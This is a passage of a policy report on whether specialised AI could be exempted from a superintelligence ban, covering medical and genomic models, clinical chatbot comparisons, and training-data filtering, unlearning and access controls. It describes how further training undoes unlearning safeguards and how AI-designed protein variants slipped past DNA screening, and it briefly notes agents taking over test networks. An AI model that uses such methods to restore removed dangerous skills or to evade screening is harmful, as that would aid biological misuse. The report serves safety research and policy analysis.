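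Another group found that Evo 2 can pick up a pattern from examples in its input, with no further training, and does this better than general language models of similar size. Researchers had assumed that this ability came from something about human language, but it now seems that a large amount of structured data can be enough. That is encouraging for people who want strong specialised models. It also means that a model can acquire a fairly general ability from specialised data.

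### What specialised models have done for patients

The best evidence of a medical benefit comes from the most mundane of these systems, which help radiologists read mammograms. *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* (Freudenberg, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 460,000 screening mammograms in Germany. Radiologists who used an AI system found cancer at a rate 17.6% higher than those who didn't, or about one extra cancer for every 1,000 women. The radiologists chose when to use the system, so this was not a randomised trial, and finding more cancers doesn't always mean saving more lives. But the study covered routine screening of ordinary patients, and most medical AI systems lack evidence of that kind.

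Developers of such systems often start from a network trained on everyday photographs. This training gives the network some breadth, but far less than a chatbot has, and no proposed ban would cover it.

The genetic models have mostly produced ideas for laboratories to test. When AlphaGenome analysed mutations from patients with a form of leukaemia, it correctly predicted that they make the cancer gene TAL1 more active. It also traced the effect of one mutation to a new binding site for a protein. Biologists had already worked this out in 2014, so the result was a check on the model rather than a discovery. Researchers have since used AlphaGenome alongside other methods. *Multi-layered functional genomics prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory mechanisms of ankylosing spondylitis* applied it to five genetic variants linked to an inflammatory disease of the spine. *AlphaGenome-enabled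 analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation* combined it with laboratory tests to study the gene behind Rh-positive blood.

In September, the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine (2026) gave its drug rentosertib to the first patient in a Phase III trial, the last stage before approval. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. It acts on a protein that AI had picked out and that nobody had previously linked to scarring. A 12-week trial showed promising improvements in lung function. People were taking the drug in early trials before ChatGPT came out, so today's general models can't have designed it.

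Isomorphic Labs, which Google DeepMind spun off to design drugs, is at an earlier stage. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* says that the company's design engine is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases in a test of how drug molecules fit their target proteins. But the company has not yet tested any of its drugs in people. According to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic raises $2.1 billion to scale AI-driven drug discovery* (2026), the company expects its first trials by the end of 2026, a year later than its chief executive had planned.

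No drug discovered or designed with AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment, with a decision due in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI-discovered drug is disputed, because its discoverers relied on physics simulations as well as machine learning.

Clinical trials are now often the slow part of drug development. The rentosertib trial treats each patient for 52 weeks, and its lead investigator expects three to four years from the start of the trial to approval if all goes well. A more general model might choose better molecules, but it wouldn't shorten the year of treatment. This weakens the claim that a ban on superintelligence would greatly delay cures, at least for drugs already in development.

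### General chatbots against specialised clinical tools

The first language models for medicine were specialised. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) reports that early models such as PubMedBERT learned from biomedical text and did well for their size. Larger general models then overtook them without special medical training. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes Medprompt, a method from that period that changed only the prompts and got a general model to match or beat medically trained ones.

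Companies have since built specialised products for doctors, and recent comparisons give conflicting results on whether these are better than ordinary chatbots. Two examples are OpenEvidence, which is popular with American doctors, and Prof. Valmed, which the EU has certified as a medical device. Both are language models that look up medical documents before they answer.

OpenEvidence did best in the largest comparison, which Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) report in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They took 620 questions that doctors had sent to OpenEvidence in June 2026. 149 American doctors compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, without knowing which system had written them. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25, Claude Opus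 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, sources, completeness and how easy the answer was to check.

OpenEvidence supplied the questions for this study and ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors it contacted completed the evaluation. Doctors may also send OpenEvidence the kinds of question it answers well. Its lead in accuracy narrowed on questions from HealthBench, an outside benchmark, but was still 14 points, and it also led among doctors who had no account with the company. The study probably overstates OpenEvidence's lead, but it is hard to attribute all of that lead to bias.

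Freudenberg and colleagues found that a general model received higher ratings than two specialised medical products. In August and September 2025, they asked ChatGPT-5 Thinking, the general model, and the specialised products OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed to plan treatment for 20 fictitious patients with breast cancer or its precursors. Seven German specialists ranked the answers without knowing their source, and ChatGPT came first in 135 of the 140 rankings. It averaged between 4.2 and 4.4 out of 5 on every criterion, including safety, while neither specialised product averaged above 2.9 on any.

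The certified device did much worse than a chatbot that no regulator had approved. If a ban exempted only approved medical devices, doctors planning these treatments would have kept only the weaker tool.

Answer length may explain some of the conflict. ChatGPT's answers averaged 927 words in the German study, against 419 for Prof. Valmed and 322 for OpenEvidence. In the American study, GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one. A preference for longer answers could therefore have helped OpenAI's model in Germany and hurt it in America. The questions also differed. A doctor who wants to know which blood tests to order after weight-loss surgery needs a quick answer with a good source, while a doctor planning cancer treatment has to weigh many facts about one patient.

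*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) covers a third comparison, by researchers at NYU Langone, which caused a public dispute. General models beat both OpenEvidence and a product from UpToDate, a medical reference company, on 500 benchmark questions. Peer reviewers objected that general models had learned from the benchmarks' answers. The researchers then added a test in which 12 doctors judged answers to 100 real clinical questions, and the general models won again. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged a conflict of interest, because the researchers had asked for access to its software for a hospital tool of their own. The researchers stand by the study and say they disclosed their interests properly.

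Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a research centre and took no part in the study, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence, a specialised tool, and takes difficult cases to a general model. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, said there was too little evidence that any of these systems improves patients' health.

### Medical training on top of a general model

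These products differ in their search tools, instructions and layout as well as their training, so comparing them shows little about what medical training adds. Google's MedGemma is more informative because anyone can compare it with Gemma 3, the general model Google built it from. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The table gives scores out of 100 for the largest versions and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model from 2025.

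| Test | Gemma 3 | MedGemma | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina photographs | 20.3 | 75.3 | 27.7 |
| Tissue under a microscope | 42.2 | 71.6 | 42.7 |
| Chest X-rays from an unfamiliar source | 26.2 | 49.9 | 37.0 |
| Skin conditions | 66.9 | 71.7 | 81.0 |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 74.9 | 86.2 | 93.9 |
| Harder expert questions in text (MedXpertQA) | 15.7 | 25.7 | 43.1 |

Medical training improved results on every test in the table. It let MedGemma, a fairly small model, beat the much larger Gemini on most of the image tests, but not on the written questions. The retina and tissue scores overstate the advantage, because MedGemma had trained on other images from the same collections. The chest X-rays are a fairer test, and MedGemma led Gemini by 13 points there, compared with 48 and 29 points on the other two.

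Other studies have found a similar split. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2%, and beat nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders. It was weaker at open-ended work, scoring about 82% on management plans and 88% on sequences of linked questions, where the best general models reached about 96%. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that MedGemma often came second, while the other medical models did no better than several general ones. Its authors warn that this doesn't prove medical training is useless, because the models also differed in age, size and overall ability.

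Very small models can outperform larger ones when the task is narrow enough. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* compared ways of sorting patients' online requests in a hospital. A model with 0.1 billion parameters, trained further on the hospital's own data, beat a general model with seven billion parameters and a medical model. The comparison was uneven because only the smallest model was trained on the hospital's data, but a hospital choosing a product would face the same choice. In *GastroGPT*, a 2025 study of simulated stomach and bowel cases, experts gave a customised model 8.3 out of 10 and general models between 5.6 and 7.8.

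MedGemma is a general model with extra medical skill, because Google deliberately preserved Gemma 3's general abilities. It is therefore not narrow in the sense that matters to a ban. Even the tiny hospital model started from MacBERT, which had been trained on general Chinese text. But MacBERT is not dangerous, which suggests that a medical model may need breadth but nothing close to the power of the leading general models.

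### Agents that do the research themselves

General-purpose models can also use specialised ones. In the Virtual Lab, a Stanford-led project published in 2025, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against new variants of the COVID-19 virus. The agents chose a method and wrote the code, with some guidance from a human researcher. They predicted the molecules' behaviour with AlphaFold, the protein language model ESM and Rosetta, a program for modelling proteins. People then made and tested 92 designs, two of which bound better to recent variants.

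Robin, a 2025 system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, relied much less on such tools. It searched scientific papers, proposed experiments and analysed the results. It identified ripasudil, an existing eye drug, as a possible treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. People tested the idea on cells in a laboratory, but such tests do not show that the drug helps patients.

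The two projects used models that are now well out of date, so they are better evidence of how agents work than of how capable agents are now. An agent needs a specialised model to predict the physical behaviour of a molecule, which a language model can't do reliably from text. It needs much less help to connect findings from different papers. Specialised models can also depend on agents. The Arc Institute uses AI agents to find and clean data on individual cells, which it can then use to train specialised models.

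A ban on general agents would leave AlphaFold and ESM in place and return the work of choosing methods, writing code and reading papers to scientists. Anthony Aguirre proposes roughly this. To find out how much it would hinder drug discovery, someone could give the same specialised tools to a group of scientists and a group of agents, then compare their drug candidates after several years. Neither project did this.

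### Which tasks need breadth?

Specialised training is enough when the input has a fixed form and contains most of the relevant information, and the answer is measurable. Finding tumours on scans, predicting protein structures and judging what a mutation does to a gene all meet these conditions. Two of the four test cases, the tumour-detection device and the biological design model, therefore don't depend on general models. A ban would do them little harm if it preserved their data sources and the computing they need.

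Breadth helps when a task involves ordinary language, incomplete information and several fields of knowledge at once, as with a chatbot for doctors. The evidence suggests that how much breadth a doctor needs depends on the question. A well-built search tool may be better for looking up a dose, while the most capable general models have a clear advantage in planning treatment for a complicated patient.

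Legislators would benefit from knowing how powerful the underlying general model has to be. Google trained the largest Gemma 3 model on 14 trillion tokens, or about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula, almost the same as Evo 2. A successor trained with the same compute would be well below the 10²⁵ threshold for the pause in the American bill, but above the cap in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement. The total compute is higher, because Google trained Gemma 3 partly by distillation from a larger model. If the best small models always need a larger teacher model, a limit on the largest models would eventually slow progress on the small ones too.

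There is much less evidence about security. Conventional programs without a language model already find many software flaws by feeding software random input until it crashes. But finding a subtle flaw often requires working out what a programmer intended, which takes knowledge of code, documents and people's habits. Michaud and colleagues' own example of a specialised security model is Meta's general Llama 3.1 with further training. The medical comparisons don't show whether a specialised model could match the general agents that took over the AI Security Institute's test networks.

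The medical evidence also has a gap, because PubMedBERT, a language model trained only on biomedical text, was tiny by current standards. Larger general models may have outperformed it because of their size rather than the breadth of their training. A fair test would train two large models with the same design and computing power, one on medical and scientific text and the other on text of every kind, and then try both on new patients. If the medical model did about as well, developers could give doctors a good chatbot without building a general model. If it did much worse, any exemption that preserved such chatbots would have to let someone keep training general models.

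## Can dangerous skills be kept out of a general model while useful ones stay?

A doctor's chatbot may need a general model behind it, but that model doesn't have to be able to help anyone make a biological weapon. Developers can filter a model's training data so that it never learns a skill, remove the skill after training (which researchers call unlearning), or leave the skill in and restrict who may use it. Filtering has worked well in experiments on specialised knowledge such as virology, although doctors and vaccine researchers need some of the same knowledge. There is little evidence yet that filtering would work for hacking.

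### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. Their filter began with a list of terms that often appear in papers on dangerous biology, such as "pathogen". The strong version removed every document that contained at least two of these terms. In a weaker version, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

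They measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test that experts wrote as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. They had to repair the test first, because always picking the longest of the four answers would have scored 46%.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, chose medicine as the skill to remove because their models were too small to show any dangerous ability. They compared deleting whole documents with deleting only the medical words and phrases inside them. If a report on the war in Syria contained two sentences about a skin disease, for example, the second method would keep the rest of the report.

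*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a narrower filter that Anthropic tried. A classifier scored each document for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the researchers removed documents that scored above a chosen threshold.

| Experiment | Largest model | Removed from training | Effect on the target skill | Effect on other skills |
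|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | 8.4% of documents in the main stage, 5.0% or 9.4% in the last | About chance on the harder form of the test | No apparent loss outside biology |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion parameters | Medical words and phrases | About chance on two medical exams | Slightly worse at biology, no noticeable loss elsewhere |
| Chen and colleagues | "Medium" | Documents with weapons information | From 33.7% to 30.8%, where chance is 25% | No significant loss at the chosen setting |

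The Anthropic result looks weaker than the other two partly because the unfiltered model knew little to begin with. The filter still removed about a third of what that model knew beyond guessing. The breadth of the filters probably explains much of the remaining difference. O'Brien and colleagues chose to err on the side of removing too much, and Rathi and Radford tried to remove an entire profession's knowledge. When Chen and colleagues made their own filter stricter, it mainly harmed the model's performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

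Rathi and Radford also found that filtering became more effective as models grew. After phrase-level filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing. When they deleted whole documents instead, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth. This trend may not continue, because a very capable model might learn a skill from the few examples that a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether larger models need more extensive filtering, and whether dangerous skills can emerge from data that a filter correctly passes as harmless.

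Further training can also teach a filtered model what it missed. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted training on 300 million tokens of text about the forbidden subjects, over ten times as much as models with other safeguards could withstand. They concede that this isn't much in absolute terms, and think that the cost of collecting good data may be a bigger obstacle than the computing.

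In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make relearning harder. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text and, at regular intervals, trained the model to do worse on some of the removed text. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about 20 times as much text, but still only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion tokens used in the original training.

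Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about dangerous biology when given a passage containing the answer. This matters more for agents, which can search the web. O'Brien separately warns that companies may be treating filtering as a robust solution for models that anyone can download, and expects filtering to fail as models improve.

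A regulator can't tell from a finished model what its developer left out of the training data. It could ask to see the developer's filter, along with samples of what the filter removed and what it let through. To measure the filter's effect, the regulator would need to compare the model with a second one trained without the filter, as in all these experiments. Training a second version of a leading model would be far too expensive, but a developer could train two small models, one with the filter and one without, and report the difference.

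Developers disclose little about filtering training data. OpenAI reported filtering hazardous biosecurity text out of a model that anyone can download, but in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, calls the companies "incredibly secretive". Not all developers filter for specific dangers yet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and adult content, and leaves detection of specific harms for future training.

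### Removing a skill after training

Unlearning is much cheaper than filtering because the developer can start from a finished model. A common method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal response to text on the unwanted subject and is designed to preserve its response to other text.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine unlearning methods on three recent open models, including a version of Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters. Some methods severely damaged the models' general abilities. One that trained the models to do badly on dangerous biology left them scoring no better than chance on general questions too. RMU did much better, cutting Qwen3.5's score on WMDP-Bio from 83.2% to 44.1% with no loss on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects.

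The researchers then gave the model ordinary training in following instructions, using 250 million tokens with the life-science material removed. Its WMDP-Bio score rose back to 78.3%. This training hadn't retaught the model any biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been there. RMU held up better on Google's Gemma 4, but the score still rose from 29.2% to 60.8%, recovering most of the drop from the original 78.9%.

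O'Brien and colleagues found the same weakness in another method, circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful text. Training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid it but did not increase the filtered models' dangerous knowledge. Circuit breaking's one advantage was that it made models worse at using dangerous information supplied with a question. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore work better together than separately, though no combination withstood every attack the researchers tried.

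A test straight after unlearning is therefore very weak evidence of whether the knowledge has gone. A regulator should test the model again after some ordinary further training, which it could do only with access to the weights.

### Putting a skill in a removable part

Some researchers reserve part of a model's network for a dangerous subject so that they can delete that part later. During training, text on the subject changes mainly the reserved part, and the rest of the network learns to work without that part.

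In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) confined knowledge of biology to one part of a small model trained on Wikipedia. The method made training on other subjects about 6% less efficient. After they deleted that part, the model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, compared with 13 million for a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method. Strict filtering of the training data did just as well as deletion, but it also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

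The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise in biology, it tends to absorb biology from unlabelled documents as well. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues tested this in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) by leaving half their training text unlabelled. They measured the remaining skill as the share of normal training needed to produce it, which was 85% with filtering and 60% with their method. This is a clear improvement, but considerable skill remained.

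Roland and colleagues gave their model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The developer can switch each one on or off, so a single training run produces 16 versions of the model. The method worked about as well as filtering in models of up to five billion parameters. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the method in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. Anthropic also warns that some dangerous skills may be too mixed up with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

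Jin and colleagues applied the idea to much larger models that had already finished their original training. These models contain many small networks called experts, only a few of which process each token. They added new experts, moved the dangerous knowledge into them, and then removed them. On Qwen3.5, removing them reduced the WMDP-Bio score from 80.8% to 32.4% and the MMLU score from 80.1% to 77.2%. After the same further training that undid RMU, the public version scored 42.8% on WMDP-Bio. The method worked less well on a third model, Intern-S2, where the score climbed back to 55.0%.

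This comparison makes the method look better than it is in one respect. Jin and colleagues kept the removable experts attached during the further training to absorb any dangerous material, then removed them. Anyone who downloaded the public version would train it without those experts. The result is therefore encouraging for a developer who wants to keep improving a model, but it is weaker evidence that a released model would stay safe when others train it.

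Removable parts would make a regulator's job easier than filtering does, because the developer has both the full version and the reduced one. An inspector could run the same tests on both and see what the deletion achieved.

### What doctors and biologists would lose

Roland and colleagues point out that the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. For example, WMDP-Bio covers techniques for altering the genomes of viruses. It also covers viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells and are used in some vaccines and gene therapies.

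Predicting how a virus might evade the immune system is another example. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that researchers used protein language models to do this during the COVID-19 pandemic, and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. A vaccine maker wants to know which mutations will defeat the current vaccine so that it can be updated, but someone trying to make a virus more dangerous could use the same predictions.

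Some developers of specialised biological models have tried to keep out dangerous skills by leaving viral data out of training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that Evo 2's makers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and that the open version of ESM3 excludes a large set of viral proteins. Researchers could still use Evo 2 to design bacteriophages for medical use, because these viruses infect only bacteria, but the model is less suited to work on an influenza vaccine. Further training on the missing genomes can also restore some of the excluded ability, so the filter does not fully prevent misuse, even though it inconveniences honest users.

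Removing dangerous biology from a general model would affect doctors differently depending on their specialty. A radiologist would probably notice very little, while a specialist in infectious diseases could lose a great deal. Published results probably understate the effect on such specialists. When O'Brien and colleagues checked that their models still knew useful biology, they left out the test's virology questions because these overlapped too much with the knowledge they were trying to remove. Jin and colleagues did include such subjects. After they removed dangerous biology, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the fall in MMLU scores, despite making up only 15% of the questions.

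Some useful knowledge is lost because filters are inaccurate rather than because it overlaps with dangerous knowledge. Shilov and colleagues note that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Better classifiers could keep much of the harmless medical text in the training data.

Rathi and Radford's experiment is a useful worst case because they tried to remove all of medicine. Their models still answered health questions, often with fluent nonsense. One response described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, which would be worse for a patient than a refusal. The model with phrase-level filtering was easier to teach to refuse. After training, it declined medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model did, and still answered ordinary questions. But the filtered models were poor at telling neurology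 from infectious disease, so a developer who had filtered out both would struggle to make a model treat them differently.

A hospital could recover some of the medical knowledge lost to filtering by connecting the filtered model to a trusted medical library, because the model can still use text that it is given. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies could offer such databases to trusted users only. This should work for looking up facts, but perhaps less well for the judgement that comes from having learned thousands of cases.

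The other way is to filter less data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes a shared process for deciding which types of biological data most enable misuse, and would restrict only those, leaving the great majority open. Regulators would also find a published list of restricted data easier to enforce than each company's own judgment of what is dangerous.

### Restricting who may use the skill

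Companies in 2026 mostly left dual-use skills in their best models and controlled who could use them. Without such controls, a developer has to choose between refusing broad categories of biology questions, which frustrates scientists, and answering more freely, which may help someone who intends harm. *BioTIER* (2026) finds both approaches in use.

OpenAI has two arrangements for biologists. Its *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a research preview of a model for biology and drug discovery in April. Since 11 September, eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply for it through a trusted-access programme, with published prices from 5 October. Early customers included Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*.

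In the second arrangement, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, vetted organisations use the company's mainline models rather than a special one for legitimate work in the life sciences. Applicants have to supply extra information about their organisation and what they plan to do.

Security staff have had similar arrangements, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted experts and the limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June.

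These products serve specialised customers and purposes, but the models behind them are general. Under OpenAI's second arrangement, a vetted laboratory gets the same model as everyone else, except that it refuses fewer requests. The Next Web describes GPT-Rosalind as a frontier reasoning model fine-tuned for biochemistry, genomics and protein engineering, and this fine-tuning need not remove its other skills. OpenAI calls the Rosalind series its most capable in biology. An exemption for specialised medical AI could therefore cover the version of the model with the greatest potential for biological misuse.

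Access rules also do not stop people who can reach the model without applying, such as the developer's staff or a thief who copies the weights. They are useless for a model that anyone can download. They also would not help a developer comply with the American bill to ban superintelligence, which prohibits possessing a system with a listed ability, however few people may use it.

For a regulator, though, access is the easiest of the three methods to inspect, because an official wouldn't need to understand what the model has learned. The official could examine how the company vets applicants, review a sample of their requests, try to get forbidden answers from an ordinary account, and check how well the company protects the weights.

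Developers could also combine filtering with access rules. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. The developer could make the complete model by training the filtered one on the missing material, which would cost much less than starting again. The complete model would still exist, but far fewer people could misuse it.

### Could a developer meet a legal duty this way?

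A law could require developers to take precautions, or it could ban any improvement in a dangerous skill. ControlAI's draft bill for the UK comes close to doing both. It would require developers to filter their data and would punish deliberate or reckless improvement of four "precursor skills".

Developers could already meet a duty to take precautions, which would require them to document their filters, publish results from a pair of small models, and test the finished model after further training. The main practical difficulty is that mistakes are slow and costly to correct. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes experiments on training data as expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. An official who found a fault in a leading model's filter would have to decide whether to order a whole new training run.

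A duty to stop a skill from improving is much harder to meet, partly because the law would compare a filtered model with its predecessor, while the experiments compare it with an unfiltered twin. Suppose a developer deletes whole documents about a forbidden field and trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. If Rathi and Radford's factor of 30 still applied at that size, the model would know as much about the field as an unfiltered one trained with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly what DeepSeek-V3 used. The next model, trained with more compute, would know more. With their phrase-level method and its factor of 7,000, the equivalent would be only about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, far less than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. That would satisfy even a strict law, but nobody has published such a result for a model trained with anywhere near 10²⁶ FLOP.

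How well filtering works also depends on the type of skill. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. Of the four skills in the British draft, only developing high-risk technology, such as biological weapons, clearly depends on that kind of precise knowledge. Manipulating people and acquiring money draw on abilities that a model could learn from almost any novel or business website, and no filter could remove those sources and leave a useful general model.

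Hacking is somewhere in between. Jin and colleagues reduced Qwen3.5's score on a test of dangerous cybersecurity knowledge from 57.6% to 28.2%, close to guessing, and the score stayed there after further training. But the test was multiple-choice, so it didn't measure whether the model could break into a network. Their general tests covered academic subjects, common sense, mathematics and following instructions, but not repairing software, so they don't show what a defender would lose. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats whether offensive hacking can be separated from defensive security as an open question. If the UK's AI Security Institute is right that hacking skill now emerges from general progress in programming and autonomy, filtering out texts about hacking won't be enough to prevent it.

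A more realistic law would set a maximum level for each dangerous skill and require a model to stay below it even after a stated amount of further training and with access to a search engine. Developers might meet such a limit for biology, though the model would be less useful to specialists in infectious disease. For hacking, they would probably have to rely on restricting access to the model, and a law that permitted this would allow the dangerous model to exist.

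## Is a specialised system safe enough to exempt?

A rule that exempts specialised AI rests on the assumption that a system with one job can do little serious harm. That is reasonable for a tumour-detection device, because its worst likely failure is missing a cancer, and medical regulators already check for missed cancers. It is a poor assumption for some biological design models, which could help a person cause a disaster even though the models are neither general nor autonomous.

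### Drug-discovery software that designed nerve agents

The best-known example predates ChatGPT. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, had software that proposed new drug molecules and avoided toxic ones. A Swiss government laboratory invited the firm to speak at a conference on how people might misuse its technology, so the company's staff set the software to favour toxic molecules instead, to see what would happen. Fabio Urbina and three co-authors published the result in 2022.

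In less than six hours, the software produced 40,000 molecules that met the new goal, as the company's chief executive, Ekins, recounts in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. They included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, although these agents were not in the training data. Many of the new molecules were predicted to be more toxic than VX.

Nobody made any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug design, points out that the exercise therefore showed how easily people could redirect such software, but did not show that the new molecules were poisonous. Urbina and colleagues admitted that they had never thought about misuse before the invitation. Their recommendations, listed in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), include a hotline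 for reporting misuse and online access that lets developers control how people use their models.

This software was specialised by almost any test. It had one task, took no action in the world and ran on the company's own server. Its makers had an honest medical purpose, but a user could change that purpose by changing a setting. An exemption based on stated use would have covered the software before and after the change.

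### How many biological models are dangerous?

Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) write in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* that most biological models pose no substantial risk, but they worry about dual-use models. For example, a model that designs antibodies against influenza could also help someone make a virus bind more tightly to human cells.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes 23% of the best biological tools as high-risk and reports that 61.5% of those are fully open source. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* says the sample was 57 tools, so only about 13 are high-risk, and about eight of those are open to anyone. A regulator could supervise 13 tools quite easily but has no practical way to recall the eight that are open source.

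Specialised models also have far fewer safeguards than chatbots. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024 and found documented safeguards in 95% of the leading language models but only 1.4% of the others. The gap overstates the risk, because some models, such as one that predicts how a harmless enzyme folds, don't need safeguards. But Hanke and colleagues also report that no legally binding rules or standard frameworks exist for reducing the misuse of biological models. A law that regulated general models and exempted specialised ones would therefore add rules where developers already take precautions and leave the rest unregulated.

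One advantage of specialised models for regulators is that their makers usually know in advance what the models will do. Scientists built EVEScape, for instance, to predict which mutations help a virus escape the immune system. General models tend to acquire dangerous skills that nobody planned. Hanke and colleagues therefore propose reviewing projects before training, when a funder decides whether to pay for them. A project would need a review only if its developers could reasonably expect the model to have a dangerous ability or planned to train it on sensitive pathogen data.

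This is cheaper than adding safeguards afterwards, but it works less well for broad biological models such as Evo 2, whose abilities are harder to predict. It also depends on scientists reporting their own projects, and Hanke and colleagues concede that some might not do so if a review could cost them money or delay their work.

### AI-designed viruses and DNA orders

The bacteriophages that Evo 2 helped to design are the clearest sign of how far specialised models have come. King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, found that a mixture of the 16 working viruses soon overcame two strains of bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus, while a comparable mixture of natural viruses failed. The researchers posted their results in September 2025, as Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* reported, and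 *Science* published them the following August.

King and colleagues' result is promising for medicine, and it shows that a model can write a complete working genome, though a very small one of about 5,400 DNA letters. They worked with harmless bacteria and a well-understood virus. The original models could not produce these genomes until the team trained them further on related bacteriophages, so a safety assessment of the original models would have missed what the retrained ones could do.

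Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* notes that somebody still has to turn a dangerous design file into genetic material, assemble it and test it, and that each stage offers a chance to stop misuse. The most practical time to intervene is probably when someone orders synthetic DNA. Many suppliers voluntarily compare orders with known dangerous sequences and refuse suspicious ones.

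In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft showed that AI had weakened this check. They used protein-design software to produce over 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and the screening programs missed many of them, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The researchers worked with suppliers on a fix before publishing. Donlon, a trade journalist, reports that the updated programs caught 97% of the most dangerous variants.

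Later results were mostly reassuring. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four repaired programs on short fragments of such sequences. Two detected fragments of only 50 DNA letters without further changes, which exceeds the American screening framework's standard, and the other two improved after upgrades. Hanke and colleagues report that the redesigned proteins were not active enough in laboratory tests to be a threat. Better design models could change that, and Horvitz still considers new screening methods urgent.

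American suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids don't have to screen orders or customers. A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in February 2026 would make them screen both. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reports a concern that the bill relies on similarity to known sequences, which new AI designs may lack. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed a letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that American rules could spread abroad because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

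Screening is attractive because it works the same way whether a specialised model, a chatbot or a human scientist produced the design, so legislators can require it without defining generality.

### Misuse and loss of control

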